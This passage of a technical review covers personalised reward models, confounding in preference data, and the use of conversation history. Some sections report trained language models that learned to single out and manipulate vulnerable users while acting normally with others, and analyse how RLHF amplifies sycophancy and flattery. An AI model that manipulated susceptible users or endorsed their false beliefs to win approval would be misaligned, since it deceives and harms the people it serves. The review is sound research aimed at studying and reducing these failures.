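Accuracy on this benchmark also only weakly predicts how well a reward model trains a policy. Ma and colleagues trained policies with six general reward models. The rank correlation between benchmark accuracy and how well the policies covered users' points was 0.37, and the least accurate reward model produced the second-best policy.

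*UXBench Pro* (Hong, Lei and colleagues, 2026) uses the logs of a large Chinese AI assistant. Its user profiles have seven facets: feedback style, age, device type, amount of AI use, life stage, region and education. It tests reward models on 800 pairs of responses, and in each pair a real user had preferred one response.

Adding the profile raised the accuracy of their best reward model from 76.9% to 81.9%. Most of the improvement came from 200 pairs in which the responses differed in how well they suited the user's preferred style. Accuracy on these pairs rose from 62.0% to 76.0%. Accuracy did not change on pairs that depended on recognising the user's present state or underlying need. All 18 general language models in the same test also improved on style, but on average they became slightly worse at recognising states and needs.

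Hong and colleagues also gave the profile to AI assistants and had the reward model compare the responses they wrote with and without it. The responses written with the profile won 50.2% of the time when there was no earlier conversation, but only 41.2% when there was. Profiles and conversation partly supply the same information, so a profile is most useful at the start, before the user has revealed much. Responses written with the profile also won more often for people who often gave feedback of both kinds (62.8%) than for those who gave none (39.5%).

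The reward model, rather than the users, judged these responses. Most assistants also shortened their answers when they received a profile, and the assistants that shortened their answers most lost most often. The poor results may therefore reflect how assistants use profiles more than what the profiles contain.

### Using one person's description for someone else

A better test of personalisation is to swap users' profiles. If a reward model predicts a person's choices equally well with someone else's profile, the profile was not supplying personal information, even if including it raised accuracy.

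Hong and colleagues ran a version of this test. A reward model given no profile preferred the assistants' unprofiled responses 62.5% of the time. With the user's real profile, this fell to 54.8%. Scrambling the profile removed 57% of the drop, so that share depended on having the right profile, and the rest came from having any profile at all.

Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, applied the test to personal weights. Their reward resembles LoRe's, but splits each weight into a shared part and a personal deviation:

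r_u(x, y) = Σ_k ( w̄_k + δ_uk ) · R_k(x, y)

Everyone has the same w̄, and training penalises large deviations δ. The weights can be negative, so one person can dislike what another likes even with only one shared reward function.

For artificial users with known, conflicting tastes, each user's own weights predicted their choices 40 percentage points better than another user's weights did. On PRISM and Community Alignment, the difference was about zero. Setting all personal deviations to zero changed accuracy on Community Alignment by less than 0.1 points. Restricting the test to the 37 people with at least 250 comparisons each made no difference.

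Adapting to new users did not help either. With the shared weights alone, accuracy for people who were not in the training data was 66.6%. Fitting deviations to five of a new person's comparisons lowered accuracy to 65.4%, and fitting them to 50 gave 66.1%.

The method could detect personal tastes if they were strong enough. When the team planted two opposing tastes in the PRISM data, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. But the real tastes may be weaker, or take a form the method cannot represent. All the shared functions were linear in the internal state of one frozen reward model. That model had been trained to score responses the same way for every user, so it may have kept little information about what people disagree on. Eldagla and colleagues therefore describe their result as a limit on what this method recovers from these data, and do not conclude that individual preferences are absent.

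They also found that a formatting error had inflated LoRe's most impressive result. Bose and colleagues had reported 71.0% accuracy on PRISM for new users, with an average of fewer than four comparisons per person, compared with 61.0% for a pooled reward model. But LoRe's published code wrapped every rejected response in brackets and quotation marks and left the chosen response as plain text, so the reward model could distinguish them by punctuation. With this error corrected, LoRe's accuracy was about 59%, no better than the general reward model it started from.

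Eldagla and colleagues did not repeat the experiment with summaries of Reddit posts, where LoRe's reported advantage was smaller. For 20 new raters with 50 comparisons each, LoRe reached 66.7% and a pooled model reached 64.3%.

There is reasonable evidence that the right profile helps with style, but little so far that personal weights fitted to a few dozen comparisons help with anything. A developer should run the swap test before committing to personalisation.

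### The costs of personal rewards

Most people supply few comparisons, and the reward model needs more of them when people differ less. Suppose a new user is equally likely to be a clinician or a patient. If their gaps are +2 and −1, three independent choices of a detailed answer raise the probability of "clinician" to 97%. If the gaps are +0.5 and −0.25, three such choices raise it to 74%. On average, each choice by a clinician provides about a twelfth as much evidence as it does with the larger gaps. Mild differences in taste, which are probably the most common kind, are therefore the hardest to learn from a short history.

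Group labels avoid this problem by assuming that members of a group are alike. A reward model that knows only that a user is a patient will favour the plain answer, even if she is a retired pharmacist asking about her own prescription. The error is worse when the label is a proxy for something else. Device type, one of the facets in UXBench Pro, partly reflects income, and a policy could learn to give owners of cheap phones simpler answers. Demographics barely improved predictions on PRISM, so the benefit of group labels may not justify this risk.

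A reward model that sees individual histories relies less on stereotypes, but the developer must store more about each person. In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) warns that a system can infer political views, health conditions and other sensitive facts from seemingly harmless preferences about style. Replacing a history with seven weights does not necessarily remove this information.

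Personal rewards can also encourage flattery. Suppose a tenth of annotators believe that a herbal supplement can replace lisinopril. One answer corrects this belief and another agrees with it. Every annotator gives an answer 1 point for being accurate and 1.5 points for agreeing with their own view. Believers then score the accurate answer 0.5 points lower than the other answer, while everyone else scores it 2.5 points higher.

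A reward model trained on pooled data scores the accurate answer about 1.9 higher than the other answer, and with β = 0.5 the policy gives everyone the accurate answer 98% of the time. A personalised reward model correctly learns that believers prefer the other answer, so the policy gives them the accurate one only 27% of the time. The rate falls because personalisation removes other people's votes, which outweighed the believers' wish for agreement in the pooled data.

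A policy can learn to single out susceptible users even without a profile of them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving normally with the others. Such behaviour would barely change averages over all users.

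In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT excessively flattering. The company later said that a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. This shows that users' approval can push a deployed policy towards flattery, although the signal was not a personalised reward model. Giving the policy a profile of each user would make it easier to target flattery, since the policy would no longer have to infer which users are susceptible.

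### What should stay the same for everyone

Gârbacea argues for personal rewards despite these risks. Pooling people's preferences favours majority tastes, so someone with minority tastes in formality, detail and tone gets an assistant that is worse in all three respects. Gârbacea also argues that personalisation can help such people without harming the majority, and that it respects their right to decide what they value.

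A system can help the minority without serving others worse only if it infers preferences correctly and uses them well. The UXBench Pro results suggest that assistants often fail at this, since adding a profile made the reward model rate their responses worse on average.

Gârbacea presents opponents of personalisation as wanting shared standards. If everyone's assistant behaves differently, regulators cannot easily audit them all, and users cannot expect equal treatment. Some also object that a system that learns people's psychology in detail will be able to exploit them, whatever its designers intend. Gârbacea replies that pooled training manipulates people too, by pushing everyone towards the same norms. That is a real problem, but pooled training does not give the policy a separate reward for exploiting each person's weaknesses.

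The two sides are closer on truth and safety than the title of Gârbacea's paper suggests. She would let style, tone, length, format and technical level vary freely, but value-laden topics only with safeguards such as transparency and user control. She would keep factual accuracy, safety-critical information and protection of third parties the same for everyone.

It is harder to agree on where style ends. Gârbacea lists length as something to personalise, but the plain answer about ibuprofen is shorter partly because it omits which patients are at risk. That omission matters for someone with kidney disease. A developer could require every answer to include the warning and let the user's taste determine only how much explanation comes with it.

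One way to put such limits into the reward is to add a bounded personal part to a shared part:

r_u(x, y) = s(x, y) + p_u(x, y), with −b ≤ p_u(x, y) ≤ b

The personal part can change any reward gap by at most 2b, so if the shared part scores a safe response more than 2b above a harmful one, no user's profile can reverse their order. Eldagla and colleagues penalize personal deviations for a similar purpose, but their penalty discourages large deviations without setting a maximum.

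In the medical example with equal numbers of clinicians and patients, the shared gap is +0.5, and each group differs from it by 1.5. Setting b = 0.75 allows exactly that much variation. In the herbal supplement example, if the shared gap in favour of the accurate answer is 1.9, the same bound keeps a believer's gap from falling below 0.4, so the ranking cannot reverse.

But even with a gap of 0.4, the policy would give believers the accurate answer only 69% of the time when β = 0.5, so preserving the ranking is not enough where accuracy matters. The developer should set the personal part to zero for differences in factual accuracy or safety and let it respond only to features such as tone and format. The shared part also needs reliable judgements of truth and safety, which a pooled vote does not guarantee.

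A bound can restrict minorities more than majorities. If 80% of users are patients, the shared gap, averaged over users, is −0.4. Patients then need a personal change of only −0.6, while clinicians need +2.4. With b = 0.75, the clinicians' gap can rise only to 1.1, short of the +2 they want. Weighting the groups equally in the shared part avoids this here, but also changes the default answer for users the system knows nothing about.

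LoRe requires each user's weights to be non-negative and add up to 1, so a user's reward gap between two responses is a weighted average of the gaps under the B shared functions. If all B functions score a safe response above a harmful one, every possible user's reward does too. An auditor can therefore check B rankings for that pair instead of testing every user. Allowing negative weights would make it easier to fit opposing tastes but would remove this guarantee.

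## When annotators write the prompts they rate

A personalised reward model can learn what patients want from an answer about dosage only if patients have rated such answers. Few patients may have done so in data from ordinary use, because people rate answers to prompts they wrote themselves. What someone wants from an assistant is a confounder, because it affects both the question they ask and the answer they prefer.

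*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) gives the example of medical experts, who ask more questions about niche topics than other people do and also like complex, jargon-filled answers to those questions more.

Visitors to public comparison sites write the prompts they rate. On Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, the platform randomly assigns two models to answer each prompt. Voting is voluntary, so *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) describes the data as reflecting people's decisions both to use the site and to vote. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) adds that visitors learn the models' names only after voting. Blind, random assignment stops visitors from favouring a particular company's model, but each visitor still rates answers only to their own questions.

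The French government runs a similar site. According to *compar:IA* (2026), its users tend to already be interested in AI or digital tools, and they may write short prompts to test the models instead of doing real tasks. The site's publicity may also have encouraged too many questions about French language and culture.

### Dosage questions and symptom questions

Suppose half of the medical assistant's annotators are clinicians, with a gap of +2 on every kind of question, and half are patients, with a gap of −1. Clinicians write 90% of the prompts about dosage and only 10% of those about symptoms. The reward model sees the prompt but not the annotator's occupation.

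| Prompts | Share from clinicians | Detailed answer chosen | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dosage | 90% | 82.0% | +1.51 |
| Symptoms | 10% | 33.0% | −0.71 |
| Either kind, if assigned at random | 50% | 57.5% | +0.30 |

The reward model learns to reward detailed answers to dosage questions and plain-language answers to symptom questions, although nobody's preference depends on the kind of question. Collecting more data in the same way would not correct this.

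Now a patient asks how much ibuprofen she can take. With β = 0.5 and equal starting probabilities, the policy gives her the detailed answer 95% of the time, whereas a policy trained on patients' own preferences would give it 12% of the time. A clinician who asks about a symptom gets the detailed answer 20% of the time instead of 98%.

The fitted gaps still accurately predict the choices of the people who usually ask each kind of question. If users ask questions in the same proportions as the annotators did, the policy gives people the answer their group prefers 80% of the time. With a gap of +0.30 on every prompt, it would do so only half the time. Confounding therefore mainly harms people whose questions are unusual for their group, and the harm grows when the mix of users changes. If a hospital offers the assistant to discharged patients with questions about their new tablets, most dosage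 questions will come from patients, but the policy will answer them as if they came from clinicians.

### When choices reveal preferences

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar treat reward modelling as a problem of causal inference. The treatment is the prompt x and the two responses, y and y′, that an annotator sees. Each annotator has a potential outcome L(x; y, y′) for every combination of prompt and responses, which is 1 if they would choose y and 0 if they would choose y′. The data contain each annotator's outcomes only for the combinations they saw. The developer wants the average of L(x; y, y′) over everyone, because applying the inverse of the logistic function to that average gives the reward gap between y and y′.

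The choice rate in the data equals this average under three assumptions:

1. Consistency: the recorded choice is the one the annotator would make when shown that combination.
2. No unmeasured confounding: which combinations people see is unrelated to how they would choose.
3. Positivity: every combination has some chance of appearing.

Positivity ensures that some people see each combination. Without confounding, those people are representative of everyone, and consistency means their recorded choices are the outcomes the developer wants to average.

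Self-written prompts violate the second assumption. Most of the people who saw dosage prompts were clinicians, so the choice rate on those prompts was 82% instead of the 57.5% that the whole group would have produced. If occupation is the only confounder and the developer has recorded it, the developer can estimate the gap separately for clinicians and patients. On both kinds of prompt, this gives +2 for clinicians and −1 for patients, and standardisation with equal weights then gives +0.5.

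The third assumption must now hold within each occupation, a requirement called the overlap condition. Suppose the data contain 1,000 choices between a detailed and a plain answer about dosage. If patients made 100 of them, the standard error of their estimated gap between the two answers would be about 0.23. If patients made only 10, it would be 0.71, nearly as large as the gap.

If clinicians rated only dosage prompts and patients rated only symptom prompts, two explanations would fit the data equally well. The gap could depend on the annotator (+2 for clinicians, −1 for patients) or on the question (+2 for dosage, −1 for symptoms). For a patient who asks about dosage, the gap would be −1 under the first explanation and +2 under the second. Giving the reward model the annotator's occupation would not settle which explanation is correct.

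Recording more about each annotator makes it more plausible that no confounder is missing, but it also makes overlap harder to achieve. *Overlap in Observational Studies with High-Dimensional Covariates* (2017) explains that richer descriptions of people come closer to predicting exactly which treatment some of them received. For example, a dataset may contain many patients' ratings of dosage answers but none from patients over 70 with kidney disease.

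### Overlap between features of the text

Overlap between exact texts is unrealistic, because most prompts and responses are unique and often only one person rates them. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore assume that a text affects the reward only through a limited set of features. These can belong to the prompt alone, such as its topic, or depend on the prompt and response together, such as whether the response is correct. Overlap then means that each kind of annotator has rated every combination of features. A reward model can then predict choices between new texts from earlier choices between texts with the same features.

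Ordinary data can lack some combinations of features. For example, complete answers are seldom short, so few comparisons show how people value completeness when length is held constant. The developer also has no list of the relevant features, so the reward model has to learn them from the same limited data.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar measured the effect of weak overlap on UltraFeedback, a public dataset that scores responses for several qualities. They simulated annotators who always chose the response with the higher value of

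r = ¼ · truthfulness + ¾ · instruction following

and trained reward models on the text and these choices, without the scores. The four training sets had 15,000 pairs each. They differed in how strongly a response's advantage in truthfulness correlated with its advantage in following instructions. The test sets contained either new pairs with the same correlation or pairs with a negative one, in which one response was more truthful and the other followed instructions better.

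| Correlation in training | Accuracy, same correlation | Accuracy, opposite correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

When one response is better in both qualities, annotators choose it whatever weights they give the two. Only pairs in which the qualities conflict can show that instruction following counts three times as much as truthfulness. If the differences in scores are normally distributed, conflicting pairs make up half of the data at a correlation of 0 but only 14% at 0.9. The correlation across all of UltraFeedback is 0.63, so weak overlap is a practical concern even in a popular dataset. More data would eventually help, because even the training set with the highest correlation contained some conflicting pairs.

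### Showing the objective without overlap

The second experiment added a confounder, the annotator's objective. In the original HH-RLHF data, people judging helpfulness wrote requests for assistance, while people judging harmlessness wrote prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. The experiment used comparisons from this data that Siththaranjan and colleagues had relabelled so that both objectives applied to both kinds of prompt.

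Kobalczyk and van der Schaar built six training sets of 30,000 comparisons each. The objective matched the type of prompt in 50% of cases in the first set and in 100% in the last. They gave every reward model the objective as an input and tested whether it could predict choices in mismatched cases, such as what someone judging helpfulness would choose on a provocative prompt.

They compared three designs, all of which started from a fixed numerical summary of the text produced by Llama-3-8B:

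- The base model adds the objective to this summary and computes the score with a single network.
- The two-headed model has a shared network that extracts features from the summary without seeing the objective. It then computes the score with one of two separate output networks, called heads, depending on the objective.
- The adversarial model is a two-headed model with an extra network, the adversary, which tries to guess the objective from the shared features. The shared network learns to minimise (loss on choices) − λ · (adversary's loss), so it benefits when the adversary guesses badly.

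| Objective matches prompt type in training | Base, mismatched cases | Two-headed, mismatched cases | Adversarial, mismatched cases | Adversarial, matched cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% | 66.3% |
| 70% | 58.4% | 60.6% | 62.3% | 67.6% |
| 80% | 56.7% | 58.6% | 61.3% | 67.9% |
| 90% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% | 68.4% |
| 100% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% | 68.4% |

When objective and prompt type coincided completely, all three models fell below 55% accuracy on mismatched cases, although all three were given the objective. Showing a reward model the confounder does not help without overlap. A test on held-out data from the same source would have missed the failure, since the adversarial model's accuracy on matched cases was higher when objective and prompt type coincided 100% of the time than when they coincided 50% of the time. Some of the final drop on mismatched cases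 may be due to a change of labeller, because people labelled the matched cases and GPT-3.5 labelled the mismatched ones. A model trained only on matched cases had therefore seen no GPT-3.5 labels before the test.

A small amount of overlap helped the adversarial model a lot. When 10% of its training data were mismatched, its accuracy on mismatched cases rose from 53.5% to 58.9%, about half the improvement it got from complete randomisation. The base model gained only one point, but it was the most accurate of the three when there was no overlap at all. Better designs therefore help a reward model use whatever overlap exists, but they cannot make up for having none.

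### What the adversarial model could discard

The adversarial design discourages the shared network from keeping any feature that reveals the annotator's objective, even if that feature may also affect what people want. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar themselves argue that the type of prompt usually matters, because a good summary is more concise than a good piece of creative writing.

In the medical example, suppose everyone wants more detail on dosage questions because a wrong dose is so dangerous. The gaps on those questions are then +2.5 for clinicians and −0.5 for patients, while the gaps on symptom questions remain +2 and −1. The adversary can predict an annotator's occupation from the kind of question, so training pushes the shared network to stop distinguishing dosage from symptoms. If it does, the reward model will miss the extra half point. A smaller λ reduces this risk but removes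 less of the confounding. To choose λ well, the developer needs some mismatched comparisons to test on.

The technique comes from research on medical treatment. *Estimating Counterfactual Treatment Outcomes over Time Through Adversarially Balanced Representations* (2020) trains a network to summarise a patient's history in a way that predicts the outcome but does not reveal which treatment the patient received. *Adversary-Free Counterfactual Prediction via Information-Regularized Representations* (2025) replaces the adversary with a direct limit on how much information the summary contains about the treatment. This limit could discard relevant features for the same reason.

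Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, use an adversary differently. They split the text's features into two parts and compute the reward from the first part only. The adversary is trained to predict people's choices from the second part, while the features that predict those choices are removed from it. The reward model is therefore less likely to lose something people care about. But in the medical data the type of prompt predicts choices well, so this design would probably keep it in the part that determines the reward. They developed the method to stop reward models from favouring length and flattery, which is a different problem from confounding by the annotator's identity.

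### Changing how the data are collected

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar conclude that changes to the model have inherent limits and call for changes in data collection. Assigning prompts to annotators at random removes the link between who people are and which prompts they rate. Zhang, Milli and colleagues did this in a survey of 15,000 people in five countries (*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, 2025). Each person chose between responses to 20 prompts drawn at random from a set of 60.

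Random assignment has drawbacks. Sixty prompts cover very little of what people ask an assistant, and annotators have to judge answers to questions they might never ask. A patient may be unable to tell whether an answer about adjusting doses on a hospital ward is good. The developer's choice of prompts also influences the results. In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people ranked responses to prompts the company had selected, and OpenAI lists the selection's effect on the feedback as a limitation.

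Developers can also ask different groups to rate the same pairs. Since the texts are identical, any systematic difference between the groups' choices must come from the raters. Few datasets allow this comparison. HH-RLHF and PRISM have one annotator per prompt, while Community Alignment, the dataset that Zhang and colleagues released with their survey, has at least ten annotators for each of 2,582 prompts. Repeated ratings are expensive. Community Alignment's annotators earned between $28 and $90 an hour, and each repeated rating uses money that could have paid for a rating of a new prompt.

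The dataset combines set prompts with prompts that annotators wrote themselves, which makes it more realistic. But the annotator wrote every prompt after the first turn of a conversation, so only first turns with set prompts are free of this kind of confounding.

Random prompts don't guarantee overlap if the responses are too similar. Zhang and colleagues sampled sets of four responses in the usual way from 21 language models. On average, only 15% of the sets contained a response that reflected traditional values, so annotators who wanted one could seldom choose it. Asking a model to write four responses that represent diverse values raised that share to 60%.

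A company with a deployed product cannot randomise what its users ask, but it can send some of their prompts to annotators from other groups. For example, patients could rate answers to clinicians' dosage questions. The HH-RLHF experiment suggests that such ratings could help even if they make up only 10% of the data. Real medical questions contain private information, though, so the company would need to get users' consent or rewrite the prompts.

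These remedies work best when the developer knows which groups matter. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar gave their reward models each annotator's objective, but logs from ordinary use rarely record it. They suggest asking people to explain their choices. A comment such as "I could follow it without looking anything up" reveals an objective that could apply to both dosage and symptom questions.

*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea on simulated robots that had to handle the larger of two cubes. In training, the larger cube was always red when the task was to pick it up and always blue when the task was to place it, so the reward model could learn colour instead of size. The method splits each score into a part related to the stated reason ("the cube is larger") and a remainder. It trains the first part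 to explain the choice and the remainder to be equal for both options.

After the researchers swapped the colours, a model trained on both tasks with reasons ranked 82% of the picking pairs correctly, compared with 60% for a model trained without them. When only a quarter of the pairs had reasons, accuracy was still 78%. The benefit was less consistent with four training tasks, where accuracy rose from 71% to 77% on picking but fell from 91% to 86% on a pulling task. The reasons were also computer-generated and correct, whereas Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that people's reasons may be unreliable or costly to collect.

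*Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives grounds for caution about the benefit of adding reasons to the training data. Three annotators compared recordings of agents' behaviour without knowing which reward model had trained each agent. In one setting, adding reasons raised the agents' preference rate from 33% to 65%. But without reasons, adding a regularisation term (a penalty meant to prevent overfitting) raised it to 68%, and using both gave 67%.

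OpenAI collected reasons from people on a larger scale in *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026). About 1,000 participants ranked responses to supplied prompts, with roughly 17 people per prompt. They also rated criteria for a good answer and could add their own. About 15,000 criteria remained after the team removed entries such as "+1" and criteria that contradicted themselves.

Hitzig and colleagues used these criteria to score new responses, which 982 people ranked in a follow-up study. The higher-scoring response won a little over 60% of individual comparisons, among both original and new participants. People's reasons therefore have some value for predicting preferences for other responses and other people. It is still unknown whether they can correct for self-chosen prompts, because participants in this study did not choose their own.

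## Conversation history

Preference data usually include the conversation so far, though seldom the annotator's occupation or reasons, and most reward models receive the conversation as part of the prompt. Earlier turns can show what the current request means. They also contain evidence about the user, such as a mention of an illness or an opinion, and the policy's earlier replies, including any errors, habits or flattery. A developer may want the reward to depend on the meaning of the request and on some facts about the user, but hardly ever on the policy's habits.

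Suppose a woman tells the medical assistant that she has advanced kidney disease and takes lisinopril. Several messages later she writes, "My back hurts. Can I take ibuprofen?" One response tells her to follow the dose on the packet. The other warns her that ibuprofen could damage her kidneys further and tells her to ask her doctor for an alternative. The warning is clearly better given the whole conversation. But a healthy adult could equally have written the last message, so if that message is the only context, the first response is more useful and the warning looks alarmist.

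Suppose annotators who read whole conversations choose the warning 95% of the time when the user has mentioned such a condition, and 30% of the time otherwise. A tenth of users have mentioned one. If the developer removes everything before the last message from the reward model's input, the model learns the average rate of 36.5%, which corresponds to a reward gap of −0.55. With β = 0.5 and equal starting probabilities, the policy then warns the woman 25% of the time. With the full history, it would warn her more than 99% of the time.

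Reward models have a maximum input length, so developers shorten or discard long conversations. In *MUSIC*, a study of reward models for conversations, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) removed every conversation longer than 2,048 tokens (roughly 1,500 words) before training. This keeps the remaining conversations intact, but the reward model learns nothing from long ones. Cutting the start of a conversation is worse for this patient, since people often give their medical background first.

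### Supplying the history does not ensure its use

Dou, Chen and colleagues (*Lost in the Context*, 2025) trained a reward model on HH-RLHF, then deleted increasing amounts of each test conversation, starting with the earliest text. Accuracy was 72.0% with the full conversation, 71.9% with half of it deleted, 68.5% with 90% deleted and 61.8% with 97% deleted. They conclude that the reward model had learned to rely mainly on the response itself.

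This is partly due to the data. Dou and colleagues also found that the text needed to judge a response tends to come near the end of these conversations, so the last tenth often contains most of it. In a more direct test, they edited a few conversations by hand so that a good response no longer fitted, and the reward model still gave the response a high score.

Average accuracy is a poor measure of this kind of neglect. If only 1% of users had mentioned a dangerous condition, a reward model that ignored it would get nearly all of those cases wrong but lose less than one percentage point of accuracy.

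To correct this neglect, Dou and colleagues had a language model mark the relevant parts of each conversation, then added a term to the training objective that raises the reward model's attention weights on those parts (these weights determine how much each part of the input contributes to the result). On helpfulness prompts, policies trained with this reward model won 38% of comparisons against policies trained with a standard one and lost 22%. On summaries, they won 62% and lost 29%.

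An older method changes the training data instead. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) point out in *RRM* that both responses in a preference pair are normally on topic, so a reward model can often predict the choice without reading the prompt. If the chosen response is the longer one in 80% of pairs, a model can reach 80% accuracy by counting words. They therefore added pairs that included responses to other prompts. When only one response belonged to the prompt, they labelled it the better one, and when neither did, they labelled the pair a tie. A long, well-formatted response to the wrong question then gets no credit for its length or format.

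This raised accuracy on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, from 80.6% to 84.2%. But a response to a different prompt is usually easy to recognise as irrelevant. Both answers about ibuprofen are on topic, and choosing between them depends on one fact from several messages earlier. To teach or test a reward model's use of such facts, a developer needs pairs of conversations in which changing the fact changes which response is better.

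Longer inputs make the task harder. *LongRM* (Tang, Ji et al., 2025) tested language models that state which of two responses is better, with up to 128,000 tokens of accompanying text. Below 1,000 tokens, the best of four models was right almost every time on questions about a single document. At 4,000 tokens, all four scored below 50%, the score expected from guessing.

Guessing cannot explain the lowest scores, such as one model's 0% on the longest reasoning tasks. Tang and colleagues found that the models often broke the required answer format or gave explanations that contradicted their choices, so some of the errors were failures to follow instructions. A reward model that outputs only a number cannot make these errors, though it may still fail to use the relevant passage.

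Tang and colleagues created training examples by having a strong model judge responses using only the essential passages, then padding those passages with the rest of the text. Training on these examples, followed by a second stage of training, raised the average score of Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, from 31.3% to 43.9%, compared with 40.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Random choice would score 37.5% on the same mix of tasks, so even the improved model was only modestly better than chance. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

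### Earlier verdicts

Developers sometimes use a general language model as the reward model and, to save money, have it judge many items in one conversation. The conversation history then includes the model's own earlier verdicts. In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) asked twelve language models yes-or-no questions about whether code was ready for use, whether a comment was appropriate and whether a meal was healthy. Each question came either alone or after 5 to 50 others whose answers were mostly "yes" or mostly "no".

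Earlier verdicts shifted later ones in the same direction by about five percentage points on average, a standardised effect size of 0.17. The effect size was 0.36 on items where the model's verdict was unstable even without a history, and 0.15 on the others. Negative histories had about one and a half times the effect of positive ones. Five earlier turns shifted judgements as much as fifty did, so trimming a long list of verdicts to the last few would not reduce the effect. Temkit recommends a fresh conversation for each item.

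About 7% of the models' replies contained no readable verdict, so the effect could be as small as 0.03 or as large as 0.32, depending on what the missing verdicts would have been.

This pull does not cancel in the reward gap if the judge scores the two responses after different runs of earlier verdicts, or if one response is clearly good and the other is borderline. Temkit's result does not apply directly to an ordinary trained reward model, which scores each conversation separately and has no earlier verdicts in its input.

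### Stated opinions

A reward model can give higher scores to responses that agree with an opinion the user has stated. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when this makes a policy more sycophantic, meaning more likely to endorse a user's false belief.

Suppose the starting model agrees with the false belief in a share p of its responses and corrects it in the rest. Let m₁ be the average of e^(r/β) over the agreeing responses and m₀ the same average over the correcting ones. After training, the share of agreeing responses is

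p · m₁ / ( p · m₁ + (1 − p) · m₀ )

so agreement rises exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀. If β is large, so that training changes the policy only slightly, this amounts to asking which kind of response has the higher mean reward. If β is small, a few very high scores can decide the outcome.

For example, suppose every correcting response scores 1, while 90% of agreeing responses score 0 and 10% score 3, so agreeing responses average 0.3. With p = 50% and β = 2, training lowers the agreement rate to 45%. With β = 0.5, it raises the rate to 85%, because the policy concentrates on the few agreeing responses that score 3. A developer who compared only the average rewards would have expected agreement to fall.

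The scores come from annotators' choices. If the Bradley–Terry model can reproduce those choices, agreeing responses have the higher mean reward exactly when the average log-odds of choosing an agreeing response over a correcting one is positive. This average can be negative even when agreeing responses win most pairs. For example, if annotators choose the agreeing response 55% of the time in nine pairs out of ten and 5% of the time in the tenth, it wins the majority vote in 90% of pairs, but the average log-odds is −0.11, so correcting responses have a slightly higher mean reward.

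To see how common the problem is, Shapira and colleagues added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions. The user either suggested a wrong answer or challenged a correct one with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" For each question, the researchers generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses and scored them with public reward models. Agreeing responses had the higher mean reward on roughly 30% to 40% of questions, and slightly more often after a challenge. The researchers then sampled several responses to each question and kept the highest-scoring one. Larger samples increased sycophancy on questions where the reward favoured agreement and reduced it on the others.

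If annotators favor answers that agree with the user, deleting the user's opinion from the reward model's input does not remove that bias, because the annotators still saw the opinion. For example, if most people who ask about a herbal supplement believe it works, a reward model that cannot see this belief will learn that endorsing the supplement is the better answer. With the opinion in the input, a developer can measure how much agreement raises the reward and subtract that amount.

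Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty on agreement that stops training from increasing it:

penalty = β · ln( m₁ / m₀ ), or zero if m₁ is smaller than m₀

In the example with β = 0.5, the penalty is 0.86, and the agreement rate stays at 50%. The penalty applies only when the user's belief is false, so the developer needs a reliable way to recognise false beliefs and agreement with them. It also doesn't remove any sycophancy the starting model already had.

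The bias toward sycophancy may be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the responses, since annotators who hold a false belief may reward responses that confirm it. Nobody has tested this yet. If it is right, sending users' prompts to other annotators would reduce both sycophancy and the confounding that self-written prompts cause.

Long histories reveal opinions that users never state outright. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected two weeks of chatbot conversations from 38 students, who averaged 90 queries each. They then asked five models for personal advice, with and without this context. Adding a memory profile distilled from the conversations increased the frequency of overly agreeable advice by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini, but had no significant effect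 on GPT 5.1. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) found more sycophancy with memory systems than with plain chat history. Both studies tested policies, so they do not show how much of the effect comes from reward models.

### The policy's own earlier replies

The history contains both the user's messages and the policy's replies, but the replies may be less necessary. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) had four language models answer each message in real conversations with different parts of the history removed. Replacing every earlier reply with a one-sentence summary often preserved the quality of the answers, as did keeping only the latest exchange. Both used about an eighth as much text. Keeping only the user's messages lowered quality modestly, and removing the whole history lowered it substantially.

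One reason is that 36.4% of the later messages made sense by themselves. Another is that old replies can make new ones worse. In one conversation, a user received code for one method of plotting data, then asked for a different method. The model kept a setting that suited only the old method, which caused a bug. It wrote correct code when it couldn't see its previous reply.

*What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Fu et al., 2026) measured this harm by replaying conversations with every earlier reply replaced by "Acknowledged". Scores rose by an average of 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1 across 2,973 conversations. The study also replaced replies one at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. In 64% of these, at least one replacement improved the result, but most individual replacements made no difference, so a few old replies cause much of the harm.

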